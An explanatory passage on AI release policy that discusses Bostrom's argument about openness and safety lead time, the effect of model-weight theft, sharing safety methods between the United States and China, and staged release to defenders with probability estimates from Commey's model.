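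The philosopher Nick Bostrom identified another drawback of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). A developer with a long lead has time to stop and make a powerful system safe. Openness shortens the lead, so a developer that pauses may fall behind a less careful rival. Bostrom also saw benefits in openness, which spreads useful technology sooner and makes it less likely that one group will control advanced AI alone.

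Theft shortens the leader's lead much as openness does, but it benefits only the thief, at least until the model leaks. An American lab that feared losing its weights anyway might therefore rush its next model instead of spending time on safety. Closing models would lengthen the lead only if the labs could also prevent theft.

Bostrom distinguishes openness about safety methods from openness about source code or capabilities. The United States and China could share ways to prevent misuse without publishing stronger models. That would reduce the harm if a stolen model leaked, though each country would still have as much to lose from theft.

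Staged release is a compromise between open and closed release. A lab gives a model to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and publishes it later. In Commey's model, the head start helps only if defenders install their protections before the public release and before an attacker gets an equivalent model. Suppose release comes after six months and defenders need three months on average. With Commey's baseline rate for state-level attackers, the defenders have about a 74 percent chance of finishing in time. If spying adds 2 per year to the attackers' rate, as in the earlier example, the chance falls to about 56 percent.
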